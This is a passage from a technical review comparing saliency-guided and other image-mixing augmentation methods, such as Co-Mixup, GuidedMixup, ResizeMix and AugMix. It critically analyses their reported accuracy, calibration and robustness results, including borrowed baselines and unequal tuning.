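Kim and colleagues trained all three methods in the same way:

| Dataset and network | CutMix, error (%) | Puzzle Mix, error (%) | Co-Mixup, error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 18-layer | 21.29 | 20.62 | 19.87 |
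| CIFAR-100, wide 16-layer | 20.14 | 19.24 | 19.15 |
| CIFAR-100, 29-layer ResNeXt | 21.86 | 21.12 | 19.78 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 18-layer | 43.11 | 36.52 | 35.85 |
| ImageNet, 50-layer | 22.92 | 22.49 | 22.39 |

Co-Mixup has the lowest error in every row, though its lead over Puzzle Mix is only 0.1 points in two of them. It also keeps the gradients from the unmixed images, so its advantage over CutMix isn't due only to saliency.

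The first row shows how much these comparisons depend on the baseline. In the Puzzle Mix paper, CutMix had an error of 23.20% with the same 18-layer design, and Puzzle Mix's error was 3.6 points lower. Here the difference is 0.7 points. The networks in the Puzzle Mix paper trained for 1,200 passes through the data and those here for 300, and the shorter schedule evidently suited CutMix better.

Choosing among many images seems to help. The 18-layer network's error on CIFAR-100 was 19.87% with groups of 20 images and 20.30% with groups of two. It was 20.51% when the method ignored the distance between salient points. Without saliency, mixing three images instead of two raised CutMix's error from 21.29% to 22.01% and mixup's from 22.43% to 23.03%.

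There is less evidence that Co-Mixup makes a network base its predictions more on the object. Kim and colleagues used class activation maps from ImageNet classifiers to locate objects. Localization accuracy was 54.4% with ordinary training, 54.9% with CutMix and 55.3% with Co-Mixup.

On ImageNet, with four graphics cards and 16 processor cores, Co-Mixup took 0.96 seconds per batch, compared with 0.37 for ordinary training. It was about 4% slower than Puzzle Mix, because calculating the saliency maps takes most of the extra time in both methods.

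### Pairing images whose objects don't overlap

GuidedMixup still chooses good combinations but avoids the computationally intensive optimisation. It splits the problem into two simple steps, pairing the images and then blending them.

The method first blurs each saliency map so that it covers the whole object, and scales it to sum to 1. It then measures the distance between every pair of maps in the batch. A large distance means the salient regions overlap little. The method pairs the two images whose maps are farthest apart, then pairs the second image with the farthest one remaining, and continues until the chain returns to the first image. Each image therefore appears in two mixed images, with a different partner in each. This greedy approach takes time proportional to the square of the batch size, while finding the best pairing takes time proportional to the cube.

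For each pair, the share of the first image at pixel i is

s₁ᵢ / (s₁ᵢ + s₂ᵢ)

and the label weight is the average share over all pixels. There is no random mixing weight, because the two maps determine the blend completely. Take the first image from the four-cell example, (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). With the original partner, (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1), the blend keeps a total saliency of only 1.02 out of 2. With (0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.2) as the partner, it keeps 1.42. The distances between the maps are 0.14 and 0.79, so the algorithm would prefer the second partner. A good choice of partner can thus replace much of what Puzzle Mix achieves by moving pieces.

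Kang and Kim measured accuracy and training cost together on the bird dataset. The cost is the increase over ordinary training with batches of 16, without parallel processing:

| Method | Extra training time (%) | 18-layer, accuracy (%) | 50-layer, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 0.9 | 67.36 | 71.33 |
| CutMix | 1.5 | 63.64 | 72.58 |
| SaliencyMix | 353.3 | 63.48 | 66.66 |
| Puzzle Mix | 138.5 | 69.08 | 74.85 |
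| Co-Mixup | 292.1 | 72.14 | 72.83 |
| GuidedMixup, spectral residual maps | 7.7 | 71.95 | 74.08 |
| GuidedMixup, gradient maps | 89.2 | 74.47 | 77.08 |

The faster version of GuidedMixup is the best argument that saliency can be worth the extra computation. In classifying bird species, it beats CutMix by 8.3 points with an 18-layer network and 1.5 with a 50-layer one, for about 6% more training time. Kang and Kim ran the competing methods themselves from published code, and they may have tuned their own method more carefully. The dataset also favours saliency, because bird species differ in small details that a random patch can easily hide or miss.

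On ImageNet, the gains over CutMix are much smaller. With a 50-layer network, the error was 22.92% for CutMix, 22.80% for the version that needs less compute and 22.47% for the version that uses gradient maps.

The benefit is greatest with few training images. With a tenth of CIFAR-100 and a wide 28-layer network, accuracy was 42.8% for CutMix, 50.6% for the lower-compute version and 54.3% for the higher-compute version. With half the dataset, the three were within two points. But plain mixup reached 49.4% on the one-tenth subset, so most of the lower-compute version's lead over CutMix may come from blending pixels rather than from choosing which ones to keep.

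Choosing which images to pair accounts for part of the gain. Compared with random pairing, it raised the accuracy of the version that needs less computation by 1.15 points on birds and 0.5 on Tiny-ImageNet. When Kang and Kim added it to other methods, CutMix's accuracy rose by 0.8 points on birds and 1.1 on Tiny-ImageNet, and Puzzle Mix's rose by 1.5 and 0.3.

### Correcting the label instead of the image

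When a random patch's label doesn't match its contents, one can change the label instead of the patch. In the four-cell example, the random patch kept 0.8 of the second image's saliency and 0.2 of the first's, but CutMix gave each class half the label. A label of 0.8 for the second class and 0.2 for the first would describe the result better.

TransMix, which Chen and co-workers introduced in 2022, does this for vision transformers. It makes a CutMix image as usual and runs it through the network. If aᵢ is the class token's attention to patch i, and Mᵢ is 1 where that patch comes from the first image and 0 elsewhere, the label weight of the first image is

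λ = Σᵢ Mᵢaᵢ

The attention weights add up to 1, so the two label weights do too. A patch of carpet that receives little attention adds little to the weight of the label "cat". The forward pass that computes the prediction also computes the attention, so no separate saliency step is needed.

The weakness is that the network helps set its own targets. If it attends to the carpet, the label gives the carpet more weight, which could reinforce the mistake. TokenMix avoids this feedback by taking its attention maps from a teacher network trained beforehand, but it requires a good teacher.

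SnapMix applies a similar correction to convolutional networks, using class activation maps to weight the label by how relevant each region is. In Kang and Kim's tests on birds, its accuracy was 70.83% with 18 layers and 75.53% with 50, compared with 63.64% and 72.58% for CutMix. It was more accurate than Puzzle Mix with both networks, and added 67% to the training time, while Puzzle Mix added 139%. On this dataset, a better label can evidently improve accuracy as much as a better image. The correction helped much less on a dataset of flowers with only ten training images per class, where SnapMix reached 59.8%, CutMix 58.5% and plain mixup 66.8%.

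### Mixing an image with itself

Two methods from 2026 avoid the labelling problem by taking all the pieces from one image, so the label stays the same. SalfMix had already copied salient regions into less salient parts of the same image in 2021. *S²-FracMix* (Islam, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) adds changes of scale and artificial textures.

The method makes a spectral residual saliency map and cuts two patches at random positions, one with half the image's height and width and the other with a quarter of each. For each patch, it draws a threshold t between 0.5 and 1 and scales the saliency values so that the patch's highest is 1. It keeps the patch only if at least a fraction 1 − t of its pixels have a saliency above t. At t = 0.8, for example, at least a fifth of the pixels must have a saliency above 0.8.

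The method then blends each accepted patch with a fractal (a computer-generated pattern that repeats at different scales), giving the fractal a weight of 0.2. It rotates the salient pixels by up to 30 degrees and blurs the rest. Finally, it enlarges the patches to the size of the whole image, averages them, and blends the average with the original at a random weight. Because the enlarged patches cover the entire image, the result is closer to mixup between a photograph and distorted close-ups of itself than to putting salient patches into non-salient regions, which is how Islam and colleagues describe it.

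They explain the benefit of the fractals with a second-order expansion like the one for mixup. If f is the fractal's weight, the average loss is approximately

E[ℓ(T(x))] + (f²/6) · E[tr(HΣ)]

T(x) is the image after every change except the fractal, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels, and Σ describes how the fractal varies within the salient regions. The second term penalises a loss that curves sharply when those regions change. The penalty grows with the square of f, so Islam and colleagues expect accuracy to rise at first and then fall. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 82.74% at f = 0.2 and 82.22% at f = 0.5. This fits their explanation, but almost any other explanation would also imply that too much fractal lowers accuracy.

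The headline results don't come from a purely label-preserving method. For each training image, the full version chooses at random between self-mixing, mixup, CutMix and ResizeMix, which pastes a shrunken copy of one image into another. The last three all blend labels. The ablation on CIFAR-100 separates the parts:

| Training method | 18-layer, accuracy (%) | 50-layer ResNeXt, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
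| Ordinary | 78.04 | 81.09 |
| Mixup | 79.12 | 82.10 |
| CutMix | 78.17 | 81.67 |
| Self-mixing with saliency, no fractals | 79.54 | 81.92 |
| Self-mixing with saliency and fractals | 81.73 | 82.22 |
| Full version, with the three label-blending methods | 82.74 | 84.91 |

With the smaller network, self-mixing alone beats CutMix by 3.6 points, but most of that margin comes from the fractals. With the larger network, it beats CutMix by 0.6 points and mixup by 0.1, and more than half of the full version's gain over ordinary training comes from bringing back mixed labels. This agrees with the older finding that mixup loses much of its accuracy gain when the labels stay unmixed. Self-mixing still contributes to the full version, because accuracy dropped to 80.24% and 82.27% when Islam and colleagues replaced it with FMix, which also pastes parts of one image into another.

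On a dataset of car models, restricting the fractals to salient regions raised accuracy slightly, from 92.27% when they covered the whole image to 92.78%. On ImageNet with a 50-layer network, the full version reached 78.54%, compared with 77.17% for CutMix and 77.54% for Puzzle Mix. It finds the salient regions without an extra pass through the network.

*InstructMixup* (Islam, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) extends the method with a generative model that edits the texture, lighting or style of the salient patches before the fractal step. A previously trained classifier then labels each edited patch, and the method discards any that no longer receive the original label. The editing happens once, before training, so it adds little computation to each training step. Preparing the edits still takes computation, and editing every possible patch in advance would be impractical because patch positions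 are random.

InstructMixup raised accuracy over S²-FracMix by 0.2 points on ImageNet with a 50-layer network, from 78.54% to 78.74%. On CIFAR-100, it gained 0.2 points with the 18-layer network and 0.3 with the larger ResNeXt. Its generative model and checking classifier can bring in knowledge from their own training data, which CutMix and the other methods in the comparison don't have. Such small gains are therefore weak evidence for the new way of mixing.

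## The case that saliency adds little

SaliencyMix is based on the assumption that a patch showing the object makes a better training example than a random patch. Qin, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *ResizeMix*, tested this by varying where the patch came from and where it went. They trained a wide 28-layer network on CIFAR-100 for 200 passes through the data. They found the salient parts of each image with Grad-CAM, a class activation map that uses gradients to weight the feature maps. For a salient patch, they randomly picked one of the highest-valued pixels and centred the patch on it, shifting the patch if it crossed the edge. For a non-salient patch, they did the same with one of the lowest-valued pixels.

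| Patch taken from | Patch pasted at | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No mixing | – | 81.20 |
| Random place | Same place (CutMix) | 83.40 |
| Random place | Non-salient place | 83.93 |
| Random place | Salient place | 83.97 |
| Random place | Random place | 84.14 |
| Non-salient place | Random place | 83.93 |
| Salient place | Random place | 84.07 |
| Whole image, shrunk | Random place | 84.31 |

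Random patches did slightly better than salient ones, which did slightly better than non-salient ones. Qin and colleagues attribute this to variety, which would suggest that variety matters more than accurate labels. A salient patch is more likely to match its label, but it always comes from the same small region, whereas random patches cover the whole object over the course of training.

Pasting a patch over the most salient part of an image gave almost the same accuracy as pasting it over the least salient part. This is evidence against the other argument for saliency, that a patch shouldn't hide the object beneath it. Qin and colleagues infer that the network can always learn something from what remains visible.

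### Shrinking the whole image

ResizeMix needs no saliency map. It shrinks one image by a factor τ, drawn uniformly between 0.1 and 0.8, and pastes it at a random place in the other. The label weight of the pasted image is its share of the area, τ². For a 32×32 image and τ = 0.5, the pasted copy is 16×16 and its class gets 0.25 of the label. The average weight is about 0.24.

The pasted copy always contains the whole object, so its label never refers to a patch of empty background. However, the copy can still cover the object in the other image.

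To show that cutting loses more information than shrinking, Qin and colleagues trained networks on half-size images made by either random cropping or shrinking. On CIFAR-100, a network trained on shrunken images reached 71.90% accuracy on shrunken test images, while one trained on crops reached 66.70% on central crops and 35.84% on shrunken images. On ImageNet, though, the two kinds of training gave almost equal accuracy on shrunken test images, 63.59% with crops and 63.85% with shrunken images. The networks were trained on crops or shrunken images alone, so the test is indirect evidence about patches pasted into another image.

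### The size of the differences

The case for variety over label accuracy rests on very small differences. Random patches beat salient ones by 0.07 points, or seven of the 10,000 test images, and non-salient ones by 0.21 points. The sampling error of a single accuracy near 84% is

√(0.84 × 0.16 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0037

or 0.37 points. Two networks tested on the same images share many of their mistakes, which makes the difference between them somewhat less noisy. But training the same network twice also gives different results, and Qin and colleagues report one figure per method, with no repeats or spreads. Kang and Kim did repeat their runs with the same network design on half of CIFAR-100. Over three runs, the standard deviation was between 0.10 and 0.70 points, depending on the method, and CutMix varied most.

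The test therefore shows no clear benefit or harm from saliency. If the two results were statistically independent, the uncertainty would be about one point either way, so the test could easily have missed a real gain of half a point.

Large patches also make it hard to detect a difference between salient and non-salient regions. A square patch covering half of a 32×32 image is about 23 pixels wide and can move only 9 pixels horizontally and vertically. Even two such patches in opposite corners share a third of their pixels, so salient and non-salient patches of this size often show much the same thing.

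ResizeMix's own 0.17-point lead over random cutting and pasting is no more secure, because it depends on the range of τ. Its accuracy was 84.31% when τ ranged from 0.1 to 0.8, but the three other ranges that Qin and colleagues tried gave between 83.70% and 83.91%, below the 84.14% for random patches.

Among the versions that cut out a patch, the largest difference is 0.74 points, between pasting the patch at a random position and pasting it at the same position it had in the source image, as CutMix does. When Uddin and co-workers tested SaliencyMix, they found the opposite effect of position and a much larger gap between salient and non-salient patches. They used CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet and a different saliency detector, so either result may depend on the setting.

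### What optimised masks add

Defenders of saliency can reply that cutting a rectangle around one highly salient pixel is a crude way to use a saliency map. Puzzle Mix chooses a mask that suits both images, and Co-Mixup also chooses which images to combine. The controlled test included neither method.

Qin and colleagues compare ResizeMix with Puzzle Mix's published results, listing ImageNet accuracies of 79.00% for ResizeMix and 77.51% for Puzzle Mix with a 50-layer network. But they trained their network for 300 passes, and the Puzzle Mix figure matches the published result for 100. Puzzle Mix's published error after 300 passes was 21.24%, an accuracy of 78.76%, so a fairer estimate of ResizeMix's lead is 0.24 points instead of 1.49. In *Survey*, Naveed, Anwar and colleagues (2021) repeat the claim that ResizeMix outperforms saliency-based methods without mentioning this difference in training.

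A shared training framework removes some of these problems. *OpenMixup* (2022) provides one, along with a benchmark of both fixed mixing rules and methods that adapt the mix to the images, mostly for supervised classification. Islam and colleagues used its code for *InstructMixup* and list these accuracies for the older methods:

| Dataset and network | CutMix (%) | SaliencyMix (%) | ResizeMix (%) | Puzzle Mix (%) |
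|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 78.17 | 79.12 | 80.01 | 81.13 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNeXt-50 | 81.67 | 81.53 | 81.82 | 82.85 |
| CIFAR-100, Swin-T | 80.64 | 80.40 | 80.16 | 80.33 |
| CIFAR-100, ConvNeXt-T | 82.46 | 82.82 | 82.53 | 82.29 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 65.53 | 64.60 | 63.74 | 65.81 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNeXt-50 | 66.47 | 66.55 | 65.87 | 67.83 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 68.95 | 69.16 | 69.50 | 70.12 |
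| ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 73.58 | 73.56 | 73.88 | 74.26 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 77.17 | 77.14 | 77.42 | 77.54 |

SaliencyMix beats CutMix in four rows and loses in five, with an average lead of 0.03 points. ResizeMix has the same average lead, so shrinking the image isn't a general improvement either. Puzzle Mix beats CutMix by 0.84 points on average and loses only on the vision transformer Swin-T and the newer convolutional network ConvNeXt-T.

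This partly supports the reply. An optimised mask helps more than a salient crop, at least in the older convolutional networks. But Puzzle Mix also blends some cells half and half, and in the paper's own ablation, its lead over CutMix nearly disappeared without those cells. Its advantage here may come largely from blending.

Results on the small flower dataset also suggest that blending matters more than saliency. In Kang and Kim's tests, plain mixup reached 66.81% accuracy, Puzzle Mix 66.71%, Co-Mixup 63.20% and SaliencyMix 57.45%, which was below the 59.14% from ordinary training. GuidedMixup, which blends every pixel according to the two images' saliency maps, did best, with 69.31% for the version that needs less computation and 70.44% for the one with gradient maps. Saliency seems to help here when it guides a blend, but not when it only chooses a rectangle.

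A compromise is to use saliency without always pasting the most salient patches. Saliency Grafting, which Naveed and colleagues describe, uses saliency for both the image and the label, but draws its patches at random. For the label, it measures how much of each image's saliency survives in the mix:

I(S, M) = ‖S ⊙ M‖ / ‖S‖

Each class gets a label weight in proportion to its image's I, which is the norm of the saliency in the visible cells divided by the norm of the whole saliency map. The norm is the square root of the sum of squares. Suppose two images have saliencies of (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1), and the mix takes the last two cells of the first and the first two of the second. I is then 0.20 for the first image and 0.98 for the second, so the label weights are 0.17 and 0.83, whereas CutMix would give each class 0.5. The random draw keeps some of the variety that Qin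 and colleagues consider important, and the label still reflects what is visible.

### Noisy and replaced backgrounds

Saliency might make a classifier more robust even if it does little for ordinary accuracy. Kim and colleagues tested this for Co-Mixup by altering the backgrounds of ImageNet's validation images. They kept everything inside the hand-drawn box around the object. Outside it, they either added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or substituted another ImageNet photograph. Kang and Kim later ran GuidedMixup on the same test. All the networks have 50 layers, and the figures for the older methods are from Kim and colleagues:

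| Training method | Clean, error (%) | Noisy background, error (%) | Replaced background, error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.03 | 29.22 | 41.63 |
| Mixup | 22.97 | 26.29 | 39.41 |
| CutMix | 22.92 | 27.13 | 46.20 |
| Puzzle Mix | 22.49 | 26.11 | 39.23 |
| Co-Mixup | 22.39 | 25.89 | 38.77 |
| GuidedMixup, spectral residual maps | 22.80 | 26.52 | 38.84 |
| GuidedMixup, gradient maps | 22.47 | 24.66 | 38.72 |

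Co-Mixup's error is lower than plain mixup's by 0.58 points on clean images, 0.64 points with replaced backgrounds, and 0.40 points with noisy backgrounds. Nearly all of its advantage on altered backgrounds is therefore the higher accuracy it already has on clean images.

GuidedMixup with gradient maps is the exception. Its error is 1.63 points lower than mixup's with noisy backgrounds, but only 0.50 points lower on clean images. The version with spectral residual maps did slightly worse than mixup on the same test.

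CutMix may do poorly on images with replaced backgrounds because they look like its training images, with a rectangle of one photograph inside another. If the object's box covers 40% of the image, CutMix's label rule gives the object's class a weight of 0.4 and the background photograph's class 0.6. A network that had learned this rule would predict the background photograph's class, which counts as an error on this test. This is a simpler explanation than the idea that random patches teach a network to rely on the background.

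In *InstructMixup*, Islam and colleagues ran the same test on more methods. SaliencyMix had error rates of 26.94% with noise and 40.05% with replacement, both higher than plain mixup's. AdAutoMix, which learns how to mix during training, had 24.72% and 38.30%. InstructMixup had about 23.6% and 37.7%, which were 5.48 and 4.01 points lower than ordinary training's, but it also lowered the error rate on clean images by 2.47 points. InstructMixup combines saliency with generated edits, fractals and three other kinds of mixing, so the result doesn't show how much saliency contributed.

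Kang and Kim also tested a wide 28-layer network on CIFAR-100-C, which has 19 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage:

| Training method | Clean, error (%) | Corrupted, error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.14 | 49.08 |
| Puzzle Mix | 15.95 | 42.46 |
| GuidedMixup, spectral residual maps | 16.54 | 42.89 |
| GuidedMixup, gradient maps | 16.37 | 41.11 |
| AugMix | 20.45 | 32.22 |
| AugMix with Puzzle Mix | 16.60 | 29.91 |
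| AugMix with GuidedMixup, gradient maps | 15.98 | 29.07 |

The saliency methods clearly beat ordinary training, but the comparison has no row for plain mixup or CutMix, so it can't separate the effect of saliency from that of mixing. AugMix, which uses no saliency, helped far more. Adding GuidedMixup to AugMix lowered the error on corrupted images by another 3.15 points, less than the 4.47-point reduction on clean images.

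### Calibration of the saliency-guided methods

Kim and colleagues also measured expected calibration error, using 10 bins and no temperature scaling:

| Dataset | Ordinary (%) | Mixup (%) | CutMix (%) | Puzzle Mix (%) | Co-Mixup (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 3.9 | 17.7 | 5.6 | 7.5 | 1.9 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 4.5 | 6.2 | 12.0 | 5.6 | 2.5 |
| ImageNet | 5.9 | 1.2 | 4.3 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

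Co-Mixup has the lowest error on the two smaller datasets, while plain mixup has the lowest on ImageNet. Puzzle Mix uses the same kind of saliency map as Co-Mixup but is worse calibrated on CIFAR-100 than both CutMix and ordinary training, so a saliency map is evidently not enough to calibrate a network.

Co-Mixup also keeps the gradients from the unmixed images, much like the change Pinto and co-workers later proposed to stop mixup networks from making uncertain predictions on every input. Those gradients could explain much of Co-Mixup's good calibration on CIFAR-100, but nobody seems to have tested its calibration without them.

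Temperature scaling could remove most of the calibration differences between mixing methods. Kim and colleagues' plots show that the methods other than Co-Mixup were mainly underconfident, which a temperature below 1 can largely correct. In Wang and co-workers' experiments, scaling lowered the ECE of an 18-layer network trained with mixup on CIFAR-100 from 13.0% to 1.25%. Co-Mixup's ECE advantage of almost 16 points over mixup may therefore matter little to anyone with held-out data for fitting the temperature.

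Islam and colleagues report an ECE of 2.8% for InstructMixup on CIFAR-100 with an 18-layer network, the lowest in their comparison, with AdAutoMix second. They measured only their own method and took the other figures from the AdAutoMix paper. Comparing figures across papers is risky because even the ECE of ordinary training varies widely between them. For ordinary training of 18-layer networks on CIFAR-100, Kim and colleagues report 3.9%, Thulasidasan and colleagues 4.9%, and Wang and colleagues 10.9%.

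Their explanation is also doubtful. They argue that one-hot labels reduce the overconfidence that mixed labels cause, but most evidence shows that mixed labels make networks underconfident. The full version of InstructMixup also chooses at random between its own one-hot method and three methods that mix labels, so about three quarters of its training examples have mixed labels. If this is the version they tested, one-hot labels can't be the whole explanation.

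Kang and Kim report no calibration results for GuidedMixup, so there is no good evidence that saliency improves calibration beyond what mixing and temperature scaling achieve together.

### Borrowed baselines and unequal tuning

Accuracy comparisons that borrow figures from other papers can also overstate the benefit of saliency. In Kang and Kim's results for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, the error is about three points lower with SaliencyMix (20.25%) than with CutMix (23.20%), but they trained the SaliencyMix network themselves and took the CutMix figure from the Puzzle Mix paper. When Kim and colleagues retrained CutMix, its error was 21.29%. Uddin and co-workers trained both methods the same way and found a difference of 0.13 points.

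Tuning is another source of bias. Kim and colleagues tried three values of the mixing strength for the older methods, unless the original papers specified one. For Co-Mixup, they report results for 21 settings on CIFAR-100, and their main comparison uses the lowest error, 19.87%. The other 20 settings have a median error of 20.20%, and only one did worse than Puzzle Mix's 20.62%. Co-Mixup's lead is therefore probably real but closer to 0.4 points than 0.75. To their credit, they used the same settings on every other dataset.

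Training time matters even more on ImageNet. Co-Mixup takes about 2.6 times as long per batch as ordinary training, while CutMix adds almost nothing, so CutMix could complete about 250 passes over the data in the time Co-Mixup needs for 100. After 100 passes, Co-Mixup's error was 22.39% and CutMix's was 22.92%, but CutMix reached 21.40% after 300. CutMix would probably have the lower error if both methods were given equal time. This objection doesn't apply to GuidedMixup with spectral residual maps, which adds less than a tenth to the training time.

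The *InstructMixup* results contain unexplained patterns. Its accuracy is exactly 0.20 points higher than that of Islam and colleagues' earlier *S²-FracMix* in 18 of 20 comparisons, and exactly 0.30 points higher in the other two. Gaps between separately trained models normally vary more than this. For small subsets of CIFAR-100, the paper's averages for ordinary training, mixup, CutMix and Puzzle Mix match Kang and Kim's to two decimal places, but the spreads differ. With a tenth of the data, the spread for CutMix is 0.49 in one paper and 1.40 in the other. The results need independent replication before differences of a few tenths of a point can be relied on.

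### Saliency maps and shortcuts

The pixels that a gradient map highlights may not belong to the object. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, its map will highlight water. Puzzle Mix would then preserve the water and might cover the boat. The network would train on more images in which water is labelled "boat", which could strengthen the mistake the method was designed to prevent.

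Maps from outside the network avoid this feedback, though they can have other faults. Attentive CutMix uses maps from a separate, pretrained network to select the six most active patches of a grid, which it then pastes. That network may also rely on backgrounds, but its maps don't change in response to errors made by the network being trained. Spectral residual maps don't use a classifier.

GuidedMixup's two versions mix images in the same way and differ only in the saliency map, so comparing them gives a rough test of whether gradient maps reinforce reliance on the background. In Kim and colleagues' test, replacing the background raised the error by 16.25 points with gradient maps and by 16.04 with spectral residual maps. If gradient maps strongly reinforced that reliance, the first increase should be clearly larger. But ImageNet backgrounds are varied, so these results don't cover the case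 where the risk is greatest, when nearly every training image of a class has the same background.

A better experiment would change only the saliency map. One version of Puzzle Mix would use each image's own map, and another would use a map from a different image. Both would keep the smooth masks, the half-blended cells and any training on unmixed images, so if they did equally well, saliency would add nothing. A third version could use ImageNet's hand-drawn boxes in place of the maps. If the boxes helped and the maps didn't, the idea would be sound but the maps too inaccurate.

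Every version would need the same training time and tuning effort, and enough runs to detect small effects. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, reliably detecting a difference of 0.2 points takes about 16 runs of each version. The researchers should measure calibration before and after temperature scaling. To test for shortcuts, they should also train on data where the background predicts the class and test on data where it doesn't, using new backgrounds that contain no object from another class.

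## Whether mixing helps on corrupted and naturally shifted images

Ordinary image corruption can make a good classifier fail. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier tests in which the error of modern networks rose from 22% on the usual ImageNet test images to 64% on ImageNet-C, the corrupted version of the same images. Training on one kind of corruption doesn't solve this, because networks tend to memorise that kind and stay vulnerable to others.

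One view is that mixing gives general robustness because it doesn't target any particular kind of corruption. If predictions change gradually between training examples, a modest change to an image should rarely alter the predicted class, whatever the cause. The opposing view is that mixing helps only when the change resembles the mixed training images. If the benefit is general, mixup and CutMix should both help on corrupted images, and any method that helps there should also help on new photographs and drawings.

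### Mixup and CutMix on corrupted images

CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply 15 kinds of damage to the CIFAR test images, each at five strengths, and researchers average the error over all of them. CIFAR-10-P consists of short videos in which one change, such as brightness, grows slightly from frame to frame. The measure there is how often the predicted class flips between neighbouring frames. Hendrycks and colleagues kept all 15 kinds of damage out of training. These are their results for a 29-layer ResNeXt, including Cutout, which blanks out a random square of each training image:

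| Training method | CIFAR-10, error (%) | CIFAR-10-C, error (%) | CIFAR-100-C, error (%) | CIFAR-10-P, flips (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.3 | 27.5 | 53.4 | 4.0 |
| Cutout | 4.4 | 28.9 | 54.6 | 4.5 |
| Mixup | 4.2 | 22.6 | 51.4 | 3.2 |
| CutMix | 3.9 | 29.5 | 54.1 | 5.2 |
| AugMix | 4.2 | 10.9 | 34.9 | 1.5 |

CutMix did no better than ordinary training on the corrupted images. It had the lowest error on clean images but the highest on CIFAR-10-C, 2 points above ordinary training, and its predictions flipped most often. With the other three networks, its error on CIFAR-10-C was also higher than with ordinary training, by 0.2 to 2.8 points. On CIFAR-100-C, the two methods were level on average.

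Pinto and colleagues measured a larger drop in accuracy. With a wide 28-layer network, CutMix lowered accuracy from 76.6% to 71.4% on CIFAR-10-C and from 52.5% to 46.6% on CIFAR-100-C, although it slightly raised accuracy on the clean versions of both datasets.

Mixup helps on corrupted images. In the table, it cuts the error on CIFAR-10-C by 4.9 points while the clean error hardly changes, so better overall accuracy can't explain the gain. It beat ordinary training with all four networks on both datasets, by an average of 5.5 points on CIFAR-10-C and 3.0 on CIFAR-100-C. Hendrycks and colleagues used weaker weight decay for mixup than for the other methods, which could have affected the comparison. But Pinto and colleagues used the same weight decay for mixup and ordinary training, and mixup's gain on CIFAR-10-C was still 5.1 points.

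### Mixing an image with altered copies of itself

AugMix lowers the error far more than mixup does, but it mixes versions of a single image instead of different images, and it leaves the label unchanged.

The algorithm first makes three altered copies of the image x. Each copy goes through a chain of one to three random operations, such as rotating the image, shifting it sideways or reducing its number of shades. The algorithm then averages the copies with random weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, which add up to 1, and blends the average with the original:

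x_aug = w₁c₁(x) + w₂c₂(x) + w₃c₃(x)
x̃ = m·x + (1 − m)·x_aug

c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the three chains, and m is a random number between 0 and 1. If m is 0.4 and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the result is 40% original image and 30%, 18% and 12% of the three copies. A long chain of operations can make an image unrecognisable. Blending limits this while still producing widely varied images.

The algorithm makes two such blends, x̃₁ and x̃₂, and the network classifies both of them as well as the original. The loss is

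ℓ(p(x), y) + c · JS(p(x); p(x̃₁); p(x̃₂))

where p gives the predicted probabilities and c sets the strength of the second term. The first term is the usual loss on the unaltered image. The second is a consistency loss, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the three predictions disagree. To compute it, one averages the three predictions, measures how far each is from that average, and takes the mean of the three distances. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for the original and 0.6 for both blends, with "dog" as the only other class, the divergence is 0.054. It is zero if all three predictions are the same. The label enters only the first term, so nothing in the loss asks for lower confidence on a blend, as mixup's labels do.

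Hendrycks and colleagues removed parts of AugMix to see what each contributes. With a wide network, ordinary training had an error of 26.9% on CIFAR-10-C. Applying one random chain to each image, without blending or the consistency loss, cut this to 17.0%. Adding the consistency loss lowered it to 14.7%, adding blending instead lowered it to 13.1%, and the full method reached 11.2%. Random alterations alone therefore account for about 10 of the 16 percentage points by which AugMix reduced the error, so its success is only partly evidence for mixing. Adding ordinary mixup to AugMix raised the error to 13.3%. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that manifold intrusion may be the reason.

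AugMix also takes almost four times as long to train as ordinary training, by Pinto and colleagues' estimate, whereas mixup adds much less.

On ImageNet-C, researchers usually divide a network's error on each kind of damage by that of AlexNet, an early deep network, and average the results to get the mean corruption error. Hendrycks and colleagues report that AugMix lowered it from 80.6% to 68.4% for a 50-layer network. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, found a much smaller gain with the same kind of network, and mixup did slightly better than AugMix. They also tested on ImageNet-C̄, which has ten other kinds of damage:

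| Training method | ImageNet, accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C, mean corruption error (%) | ImageNet-C̄, mean corruption error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.7 | 76.7 | 79.4 |
| Label smoothing | 76.6 | 75.2 | 77.1 |
| Mixup | 76.7 | 71.7 | 71.4 |
| AugMix | 76.2 | 72.8 | 74.8 |

Label smoothing and mixup are equally accurate on clean images, but mixup's error on ImageNet-C is 3.5 points lower. Neither softer labels nor higher clean accuracy can explain the difference, so the blended images must contribute. Mixup's advantage over AugMix is also larger on ImageNet-C̄ than on ImageNet-C, which suggests that its benefit isn't specific to that better-known test. AugMix may have done less well here partly because of training length, since Hendrycks and colleagues trained it for 180 passes through the data, while Yang and colleagues used standard recipes.

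PixMix, introduced by Hendrycks and co-workers in 2022, also keeps the label of the original image. It repeatedly combines the image with fractals and other complex synthetic pictures by adding or multiplying their pixels. NoisyMix, from Erichson and co-workers, is closer to mixup because it blends hidden features and their labels. It also injects noise and adds a stability loss that encourages similar predictions for clean and perturbed versions of an image. Because NoisyMix trains with noise, and three of the 15 kinds of damage in the CIFAR tests are noise, its results there are weaker evidence of robustness to unfamiliar damage than AugMix's.

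### Why the kind of damage matters

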